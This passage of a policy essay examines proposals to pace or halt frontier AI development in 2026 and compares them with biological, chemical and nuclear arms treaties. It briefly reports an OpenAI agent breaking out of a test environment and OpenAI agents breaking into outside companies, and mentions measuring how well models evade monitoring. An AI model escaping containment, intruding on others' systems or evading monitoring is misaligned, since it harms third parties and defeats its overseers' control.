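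*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, was also about preparation. Its signatories, eventually 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The Decoder noted that the signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, went further than the letter and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

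The calls for a slowdown came in September. On the 4th, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. Two days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). On the 12th, Amodei published his plan for a slowdown, under which "progress will still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, wrote Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

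Neither government was receptive. Trump played down the calls on 13 September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day, China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

Trump's remark sounds like the reasoning of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, but Beijing's reply is harder to interpret. In his essay, Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese companies from using chips in foreign data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the reaction to this combination. China was rejecting a slowdown that would have kept it behind, so we can infer little from its reply about how it would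 respond to an equal halt. Castillo and Chan also reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought China's position might change once its companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. His colleague Anton Leicht was less hopeful about Washington. They wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that companies would first have to agree on what counts as pacing and how to check it, and the government would then have to let them coordinate and bind any that refused. Leicht saw little interest from Trump and thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

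By September, AI had risen to the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After their meeting that month, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. The talks may make a later deal easier, but they did not limit frontier development.

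Britain's proposal is also about safeguards, and a country could accept all of it and continue to build. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses.

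### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's November proposal came closer to a rule about when to stop. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Pachocki wanted shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. If none could, the limit would act as a halt at that level of capability.

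But Altman and Brockman did not say in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". However, OpenAI had already suspended work on its strongest models once, in September, "at a real competitive cost", after one of its agents broke out of a test environment.

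Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It welcomed the idea of shared measures and published its own figures, but objected to relying on perplexity. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, which can greatly increase its abilities.

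The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the figures Kaplan used to show this in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on the first stage of training would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment.

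Kaplan would also track how capable a model is overall, how well it evades monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A halt based on total training compute would avoid the first objection, because it would count the compute used in both stages. But a slowdown needs a measure that allows some progress and forbids the rest, and the two leading American companies had not agreed on one. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting all the frontier developers to agree would be difficult.

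By then Amodei was willing to support a pause if China joined it, as a player in an assurance game would be. He speaks for a company, though, and companies can show a government that a halt has support in the industry but can't sign a treaty or bind China.

### What the public would support

Voters could push a reluctant government towards a halt. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites surveys from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that the American and British public might support limits on AI development. There is little data for most other countries. Finke does not quote the survey questions, and their wording matters a great deal.

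Similar-sounding survey questions can measure different views. "Should companies develop AI more slowly?" is about a slowdown and does not mention other countries. "Should your country stop if China also stops?" measures support for a mutual halt, while "Should your country stop even if China continues?" measures support for stopping alone. Someone in an assurance game would answer yes to the second question and no to the third. A large majority for slower development would therefore be weak evidence that people support a treaty, and opposition to stopping alone would not be evidence that they oppose one.

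### China and permanent second place

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in October 2026 that China will refuse permanent second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to obtain a mutual deal.

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI vary. Finke assumes seven months. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, suggested "three to six months", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. Chan put the gap at several months or more, and AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* said it had narrowed in recent years. But Bessent said in a clip played by Brookings that China was "trailing substantially". These estimates may refer to different models and dates, and comparing finished models can miss what companies have not released.

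A seven-month lead amounts to roughly a fivefold advantage in effective compute at the rates of progress described earlier, with training compute growing fivefold and better methods cutting compute needs to a third each year. That advantage might be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. The lead is also short enough for China to believe it can catch up, so it would be giving up a lot by promising to stay behind.

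An exclusive regime led by the United States would require China to make that promise, while a halt would require less. But China might object to a halt if both countries restarted from where they had stopped, since it would still be seven months behind. Negotiators could let China reach the current American level before the halt began, or agree on a shared limit for the restart, as Plan A does. The American government might refuse either concession, since Bessent's stated aim was to "keep that lead".

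Threatening to slow China's AI development could help secure a halt only if China could avoid the penalty by stopping. If the United States restricted chips whatever China did, the restrictions would slow China down without giving it a reason to agree. Amodei's September plan had this weakness, since he wanted the chip controls to continue alongside the slowdown. A better offer would tighten controls if China raced and relax them as it complied. It would also have to bind American companies, because otherwise China would be negotiating the terms on which it lost the race.

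AI Frontiers suggests that the Trump administration's preference for bilateral deals may create opportunities for this kind of bargain, even while the two countries compete. That is plausible, but a president who likes making deals may be just as willing to replace them.

### How a halt could end

Governments would have to keep to a halt after the people who negotiated it had left office. The United States elects a president every four years, so a five-year halt would have to survive at least one election. If the United States and China each had a 4% chance of leaving each year, the chance that at least one would leave within five years would be about a third. That is roughly the failure rate at which a halt stopped being the safer choice in the earlier example. Over 20 years, the chance would be about 80%.

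Finke's plan for a five-year halt assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined. During the halt, a new organisation would propose conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. Governments themselves would then have to accept the conditions, because those that disagreed about the risks might not let a group of experts decide for them.

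Other conditions for relaxing a halt also have weaknesses. The parties could relax it after a period without serious AI incidents, but anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an incident. They could also wait until researchers solved a list of safety problems, but companies would then have a strong incentive to satisfy the list's wording without making AI safe. None of the major arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke studied specified when it would have achieved its purpose.

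Under Finke's plan, a state could withdraw before the five years were up if extraordinary events justified it and it gave four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider could catch up in this way, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

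Either leading power could also use this clause against the other. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to prepare but would begin seven months behind. MIRI's 12-month notice period, combined with the surrender of large chip clusters, would make leaving much less attractive. These terms might also discourage governments from joining, since they often want a way out in case their view of the risks changes.

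A fixed end date is most dangerous in a prisoner's dilemma. If each side expects the other to race once the halt expires, both will prepare early, and either may break the agreement first. Finke warns that developers could spend the final years of the halt getting ready. In an assurance game, both governments would prefer to renew the halt as long as each expected the other to. A series of short terms could therefore work well if both governments are frightened, but it would give them repeated chances to leave if both are ambitious.

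Penalties could make leaving a halt less attractive, but Finke assumes that no state would be able to switch off another state's chips. The leading powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. That may be enough while neither expects to gain much by leaving, but a government that thought superintelligence was close and controllable might give up its reputation to get it.

### When refusal makes a halt infeasible

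Someone who calls a halt infeasible may mean that nobody could carry it out, or only that the governments that profit from building will not agree to it. Wiens (2012), in *Demands of Justice, Feasible Alternatives, and the Need for Causal Analysis*, offers a way to separate these claims. On this account, justice can require an agent to carry out a reform only if the reform is feasible and would make things more just. But when we judge feasibility, we have to assume that the agent wants to carry out the reform and will bear whatever burdens morality requires. Otherwise, a government could escape a duty just by refusing to perform it.

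Other agents' refusal does count, because it is at least partly beyond the agent's control. The same halt can therefore be feasible for one state and infeasible for another:

| Obstacle | Who can cite it as a reason why a halt is infeasible |
|---|---|
| Nobody can find small hidden laboratories | Every state, if a halt could not work without finding them |
| China refuses an equal halt | The United States, if it has made a serious offer |
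| The United States refuses an equal halt | China on the same condition, and states with no influence over Washington |
| American leaders want to win the race | Other states, but not the United States |

This could produce a standoff in which the United States and China blame each other. Each would be right that it could not bring about a mutual halt alone. But Wiens also uses the philosopher Pablo Gilabert's idea of a dynamic duty, under which an agent that cannot carry out a reform now but can create the conditions for it has a duty to create them. Either government could offer to stop if the other did, pay for better verification and open some of its data centres to inspectors. A government that had tried none of this could not use its rival's refusal as an excuse.

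The preparations of 2026 were worthwhile for this reason, even though they halted nothing. *Pacing the Frontier* called for the tools that a later agreement would need. But the duty is to make a halt possible, and a government that kept funding verification research while rejecting every offer would not fulfill it.

A halt could cause a stock market crash that hurts pensioners as well as company founders. Axios reported that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth was in those shares. Wiens's condition covers only the losses that morality requires a government to bear, so American leaders could argue that it doesn't cover these. That argument would be reasonable if the risk of extinction were one in a million, but very hard to defend if the risk were 10%, particularly to people abroad who own none of the shares.

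Companies are also poor judges of when the downsides become too great. Karpf objected to letting Amodei set the industry's pace partly because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei's concern may be sincere, but Anthropic's shareholders could benefit whether the industry slowed down in a way that preserved the company's lead or the company kept building.

Wiens asks for an account of what actually stands in a reform's way. Supporters of a halt therefore have to explain what would overcome commercial pressure and rivalry between states, not just point out that governments could sign a treaty. The best evidence from 2026 suggests that seeing a failure at first hand can change minds. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, Altman said in a podcast interview quoted by Axios that AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new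 levels of capability. He said he had felt the incident "viscerally". Presidents don't see such failures as directly, and Trump was still talking about winning two months later. A worse incident might change his mind, but it might also convince him that the United States needed stronger AI for its defence.

### What excluded states should accept

If a ferry owner refuses to buy life jackets, passengers who have no other way across may still be right to board. But if someone drowns, the owner can't defend himself by saying that no safer ferry was available, because his refusal is the reason there wasn't one.

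A permitted state would be in the owner's position if its refusal were the only thing preventing a halt. In the invented figures from earlier, a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and an exclusive regime 4%. If India could not change Washington's mind, those would be its only options, and it might rightly accept the exclusive regime. Washington could not use the same comparison to justify its exemption if China were willing to stop, because Washington could then also choose a halt, which would carry a 1% risk if it held.

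If a permitted state refused a halt, excluded states might have a moral reason not to interfere with the regime, while the permitted state still lacked a justification for running it on those terms. Buchanan and Keohane's right to rule includes both parts. Comparative benefit alone does not reveal the missing justification, because it depends on whether a better alternative is feasible, regardless of who made it infeasible. A permitted state should not gain legitimacy by blocking the alternative that would have cast doubt on its rule.

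The permitted state would have a stronger case for its exemption if its rival had rejected a fair and verifiable offer of an equal halt. It could then truthfully say that it could not bring about a halt, and its exemption would have to be judged against the remaining options. It would still owe excluded states an explanation of why it, rather than a broader project, should build frontier AI.

Excluded states should also be careful about treating a refusal as final. A government may say it will never stop building in the hope of getting others to accept its terms. If excluded states accept at once, they reward the refusal and may give up the leverage that could have changed it. This matters most for countries that control part of the chip supply, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, while Malawi has less to lose by accepting early.

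A state that accepts the arrangement can still refuse to call it fair. It could ask for compensation, a short term, and a clause ending the exemption if the other leading states offer a halt that inspectors can verify. A permitted state that was building only because its rivals would not stop should not object to that clause.

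## What earlier bans and two-tier treaties show

If the states permitted to build frontier AI promised to give up their exemption later, the arrangement would resemble the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament and requires all other members to do without them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) each apply a single ban to all their members.

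| Treaty | Rule | Members | How members check | Known cheating and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, in force 1975 | Nobody may have biological weapons | 189 | No inspectors; members can consult or complain to the UN Security Council | A huge secret Soviet programme; no penalty |
| CWC, in force 1997 | Nobody may have chemical weapons | 193 | Declarations, routine inspections, and surprise inspections on request | Syria hid and used chemical weapons; missile strikes and loss of its vote |
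| NPT, in force 1970 | Five states may keep nuclear weapons; other members may not acquire them | 191 | Inspectors account for nuclear material in the states without weapons | Iraq, Libya, North Korea and others; sanctions, bargaining and sometimes force |
| TPNW, in force 2021 | Nobody may have nuclear weapons | 75, plus 26 that have only signed | Existing nuclear inspections; no body yet to verify disarmament | None known, but no member had weapons to give up |

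SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) 190 members, while *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives it 189. The lower figure is probably right, because the United Nations counted 187 in December 2024 and only two states joined in 2025.

### Equal rules with and without inspectors

The BWC and the CWC are equally fair to their members, but their records are very different. The Soviet Union helped draft the BWC and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many at sites that looked like ordinary vaccine or drug factories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. Russia's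 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and really did stop its programme. But Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If his superiors believed the same, the two countries may have been in an assurance game that failed because neither could see what the other was doing.

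The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has no inspectors. Its members' options include consulting each other and asking the Security Council to investigate, according to a United Nations (2025) background paper. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. In 2022, Russia asked for an investigation into laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported, and only China voted with it. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Talks on strengthening the treaty were deadlocked again in 2025, and members could not adopt a programme of work at their annual meeting that December, according to the meeting's official United Nations report.

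The CWC has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. Russia and the United States had owned more than 90% of the total. Both missed their final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven, and neither suffered a serious penalty.

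India's behaviour is the best evidence that equal rules can win compliance. After years of denying that it had chemical weapons, India joined the CWC, declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes in 1997 and had destroyed it all by 2009. Yet in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons in defiance of the unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had always refused to sign. Equal rules may not fully explain the difference, because chemical weapons mattered much less to India's security than nuclear weapons did.

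Syria joined the CWC in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction but kept some back, and its forces used sarin and chlorine in later attacks. International investigators found the Syrian government responsible for several of these. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, so a majority of CWC members gave the OPCW the power to identify attackers itself. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France.

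The comparison suggests that equal rules do little for compliance unless members can check on each other. Even then, inspectors can uncover cheating without stopping it, especially when the cheating state has a powerful ally. But inspections may not explain the whole difference between the two treaties, because thousands of tonnes of nerve agent are hard to hide, whereas a laboratory can regrow a biological weapon from a vial.

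### The unequal treaty that nearly everyone joined

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The NPT recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining. Of more than 180 members that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, only North Korea is known to have built them.

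The treaty only partly explains why more states didn't build nuclear weapons. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan made a bomb less necessary for them, and building one was expensive and difficult. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke attributes states' acceptance of nuclear inspections to a strong belief in the danger. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke says states then gave an international body a level of control that was unprecedented for a voluntary agreement.

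Iran is now the treaty's hardest case. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. In September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China had opposed the vote and can veto any measure. A similar report in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions.

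Some Iranian politicians want to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In September, lawmakers proposed a bill to withdraw, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged officials to consider withdrawing, as 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) reported in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*.

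The bombing damaged the nuclear programme but left inspectors unable to verify what had happened to the material at those sites. Under either AI regime, a government that bombed a suspected data centre might likewise destroy the chips there but lose all access to chips elsewhere.

### Is nuclear inequality justified?

India made the best-known case against the NPT after its 1998 nuclear tests. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in *Foreign Affairs*. Western governments insisted that nuclear weapons kept them safe, and Singh asked why deterrence should work for them and not for India. Nuclear powers protected much of the northern hemisphere, while India faced a nuclear-armed China and a hostile Pakistan without such protection.

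Singh also objected that the inequality had become permanent. The NPT was originally due to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, observes that this committed the non-nuclear members to renouncing nuclear weapons however serious the threats they faced. They got no deadline for the five nuclear-armed members to disarm.

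Singh wanted either global disarmament or "equal and legitimate security for all". These are opposite remedies, and India chose the second after calling for the first for decades. An excluded state could do the same with AI. The complaint that an exclusive regime is unfair supports both a universal halt and a rival project, and a government that can't get the halt may decide to build.

Joseph Nye had defended the inequality 13 years earlier in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985). Nye, a Harvard political scientist, had helped run the Carter administration's policy on nuclear proliferation. He argued that most states accepted the treaty because they would be less safe if their neighbours had the bomb. They might value that safety more than equality, and could reasonably agree to an unequal arrangement that lowered the risk of nuclear war for everyone. But his argument held only if the nuclear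 powers kept their weapons for defence, took special care to avoid using them, and worked to reduce the danger to others.

Nye's argument works well against the spread of nuclear weapons to dozens of states. It is weaker against disarmament by every state, which would also treat them equally. A defender of the argument could reply that a world without nuclear weapons would be dangerous because a state that hid ten bombs could threaten all the rest. Sceptics of an AI halt make a similar argument about a covert AI project.

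The five nuclear powers have done little lately to meet Nye's conditions. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), the president of the UN General Assembly noted that those arsenals have no binding limits for the first time since 1972. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president expects the total to grow.

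In May the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. But *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. An early version had included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean the five may keep their weapons indefinitely. That principle was gone by the fourth version, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the nuclear powers afterwards that they were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

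Most states that promised not to build nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have so far kept that promise. The treaty has lasted 56 years with few defections, which is good evidence that unequal rules can be stable even when many members resent them. But the excluded states were promised something in return, and they could see that a neighbour's bomb would endanger them. The main nuclear exporters also made an exception for India, which was strong enough to defy the rules. In 2008 they let it buy civilian nuclear technology although it had kept its weapons and still refused to join the treaty.

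### A ban without the nuclear powers

Many states that were tired of waiting for disarmament wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), and 122 voted for it in 2017. According to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have the NATO countries, Australia, Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) shows that ratification fell behind that of the other major treaties on weapons of mass destruction about three and a half years after the TPNW opened for signature.

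Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York in the week to 4 December 2026. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that their declaration called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy". But the treaty has not removed any warheads. Its text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), leaves members to choose an authority to verify disarmament, but no nuclear state has yet submitted any disarmament for verification.

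Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty never expected quick disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* summarises their case that the ban closes a legal gap, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not expressly outlaw nuclear weapons, and that it can make governments rely less on these weapons. A ban might do this slowly by changing what people consider acceptable, but such slow change would be of limited use to supporters of an AI halt if superintelligence is only a few years away.

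The strongest states backed the other two equal bans. In 1971 Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts of the BWC, and in 1990 they agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, three years before the CWC opened for signature. Their support did not guarantee compliance, as the Soviet programme shows, but eliminating most of the world's chemical weapons would have been impossible without it.

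The NPT could work without some of the strongest states because it did not require them to disarm by any date. China and France joined only in 1992, and their 22-year absence did little to stop the treaty from restraining others. An equal ban on frontier AI would need the strongest states to join, because if the United States or China stayed out, some of the world's most important laboratories would keep working.

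### Why the nuclear record may mislead

Four treaties are too few to separate the effect of equal rules from other factors. Only one of them is unequal, and it covers the most valuable of the three kinds of weapon. Including other treaties could also change the conclusion. The 1997 landmine ban, for example, greatly reduced the production and trade of landmines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

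The United States gave up biological weapons fairly easily because they were unreliable and it already had nuclear weapons. Frontier AI may bring large profits as well as military power, and the companies that stand to profit will lobby to keep building it. States might therefore defend their right to AI more stubbornly than they defended biological weapons. But if enough leaders come to think that a superintelligence would kill its owner, they may find superintelligence easier to give up than a nuclear arsenal.

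Nuclear inspectors can account for material by weight. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. That amount stays the same, while the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by about a factor of three each year. Counting AI chips would be the nearest equivalent, but inspectors can't account for copied models or better training methods in the same way. In this respect AI resembles biology, where equipment also has civilian uses and knowledge spreads easily, and the record of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is not encouraging.

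Matching the NPT's success would also not be enough for a halt. Four countries have built their first nuclear weapons since 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Three of them were outside the treaty at the time, but a universal halt would have to stop outsiders too. At that average rate of four in 56 years, or one every 14 years, the chance of at least one new builder would be about 30% over five years and 76% over 20. The world has survived North Korea's bombs, partly because other states can deter it. If MIRI is right, a single successful builder of superintelligence could cause human extinction.

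The same rate would be a problem for an exclusive regime, which also has to keep outsiders from building. Neither figure is a forecast, because building a bomb and training a model are such different tasks.

Finally, nuclear weapons existed long before the NPT. The five recognised powers had all tested one by 1964, so the treaty accepted an inequality that nobody could easily reverse. No state has a superintelligence, so an exclusive AI regime would permit a few states to create the inequality, which makes Nye's defence harder to apply to AI. For the same reason, a halt would not require anyone to dismantle a superintelligence. But no superintelligence has destroyed a city, so the fear that Finke thinks persuaded governments to accept nuclear inspectors may be much weaker for AI.

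### The treaties behind the AI proposals

Belfield explicitly uses the NPT as a model. The Secure Chips Agreement would reward compliance with chips, much as the NPT offers its members help with nuclear energy. The allied project would give a small group rights that others lack, as the NPT does. MAGIC has a similar two-tier structure, although its single permitted builder would be an international body. None of these plans commits the permitted builder to stop if rivals offer to stop too. Adding such a promise would make them fairer, but the NPT shows that it may achieve little without a deadline or anyone to judge whether it has been kept.

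Amodei's coalition is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters that the United States and others formed after India's first nuclear test in 1974. India had made the plutonium in a reactor Canada supplied for peaceful use. The exporters could tighten their rules without waiting for a world treaty, as Amodei's democracies could with chips. But they wrote those rules without the countries the rules affected, and later made an exception for India largely because the United States wanted a closer partnership with it.

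PauseAI wants every UN member to sign its proposed treaty, which would then have wider authority than an agreement between two powers. If the leading AI states refused and the rest went ahead, the result would resemble the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is more like the campaign that preceded that treaty, since it aims to change opinion before anyone has agreed on inspections.

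The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues most resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Both apply the same prohibitions to every member, require members to declare sites, and allow surprise inspections. Under the CWC, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The AI draft instead requires unanimous approval, which gives the United States and China each a veto. Adopting the CWC's rule would remove those vetoes without changing the limits on training.

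Even the right to request surprise inspections might not be enough. By 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested one, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and might invite another in return. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by choosing some inspection sites at random, so that no government had to accuse another of cheating.
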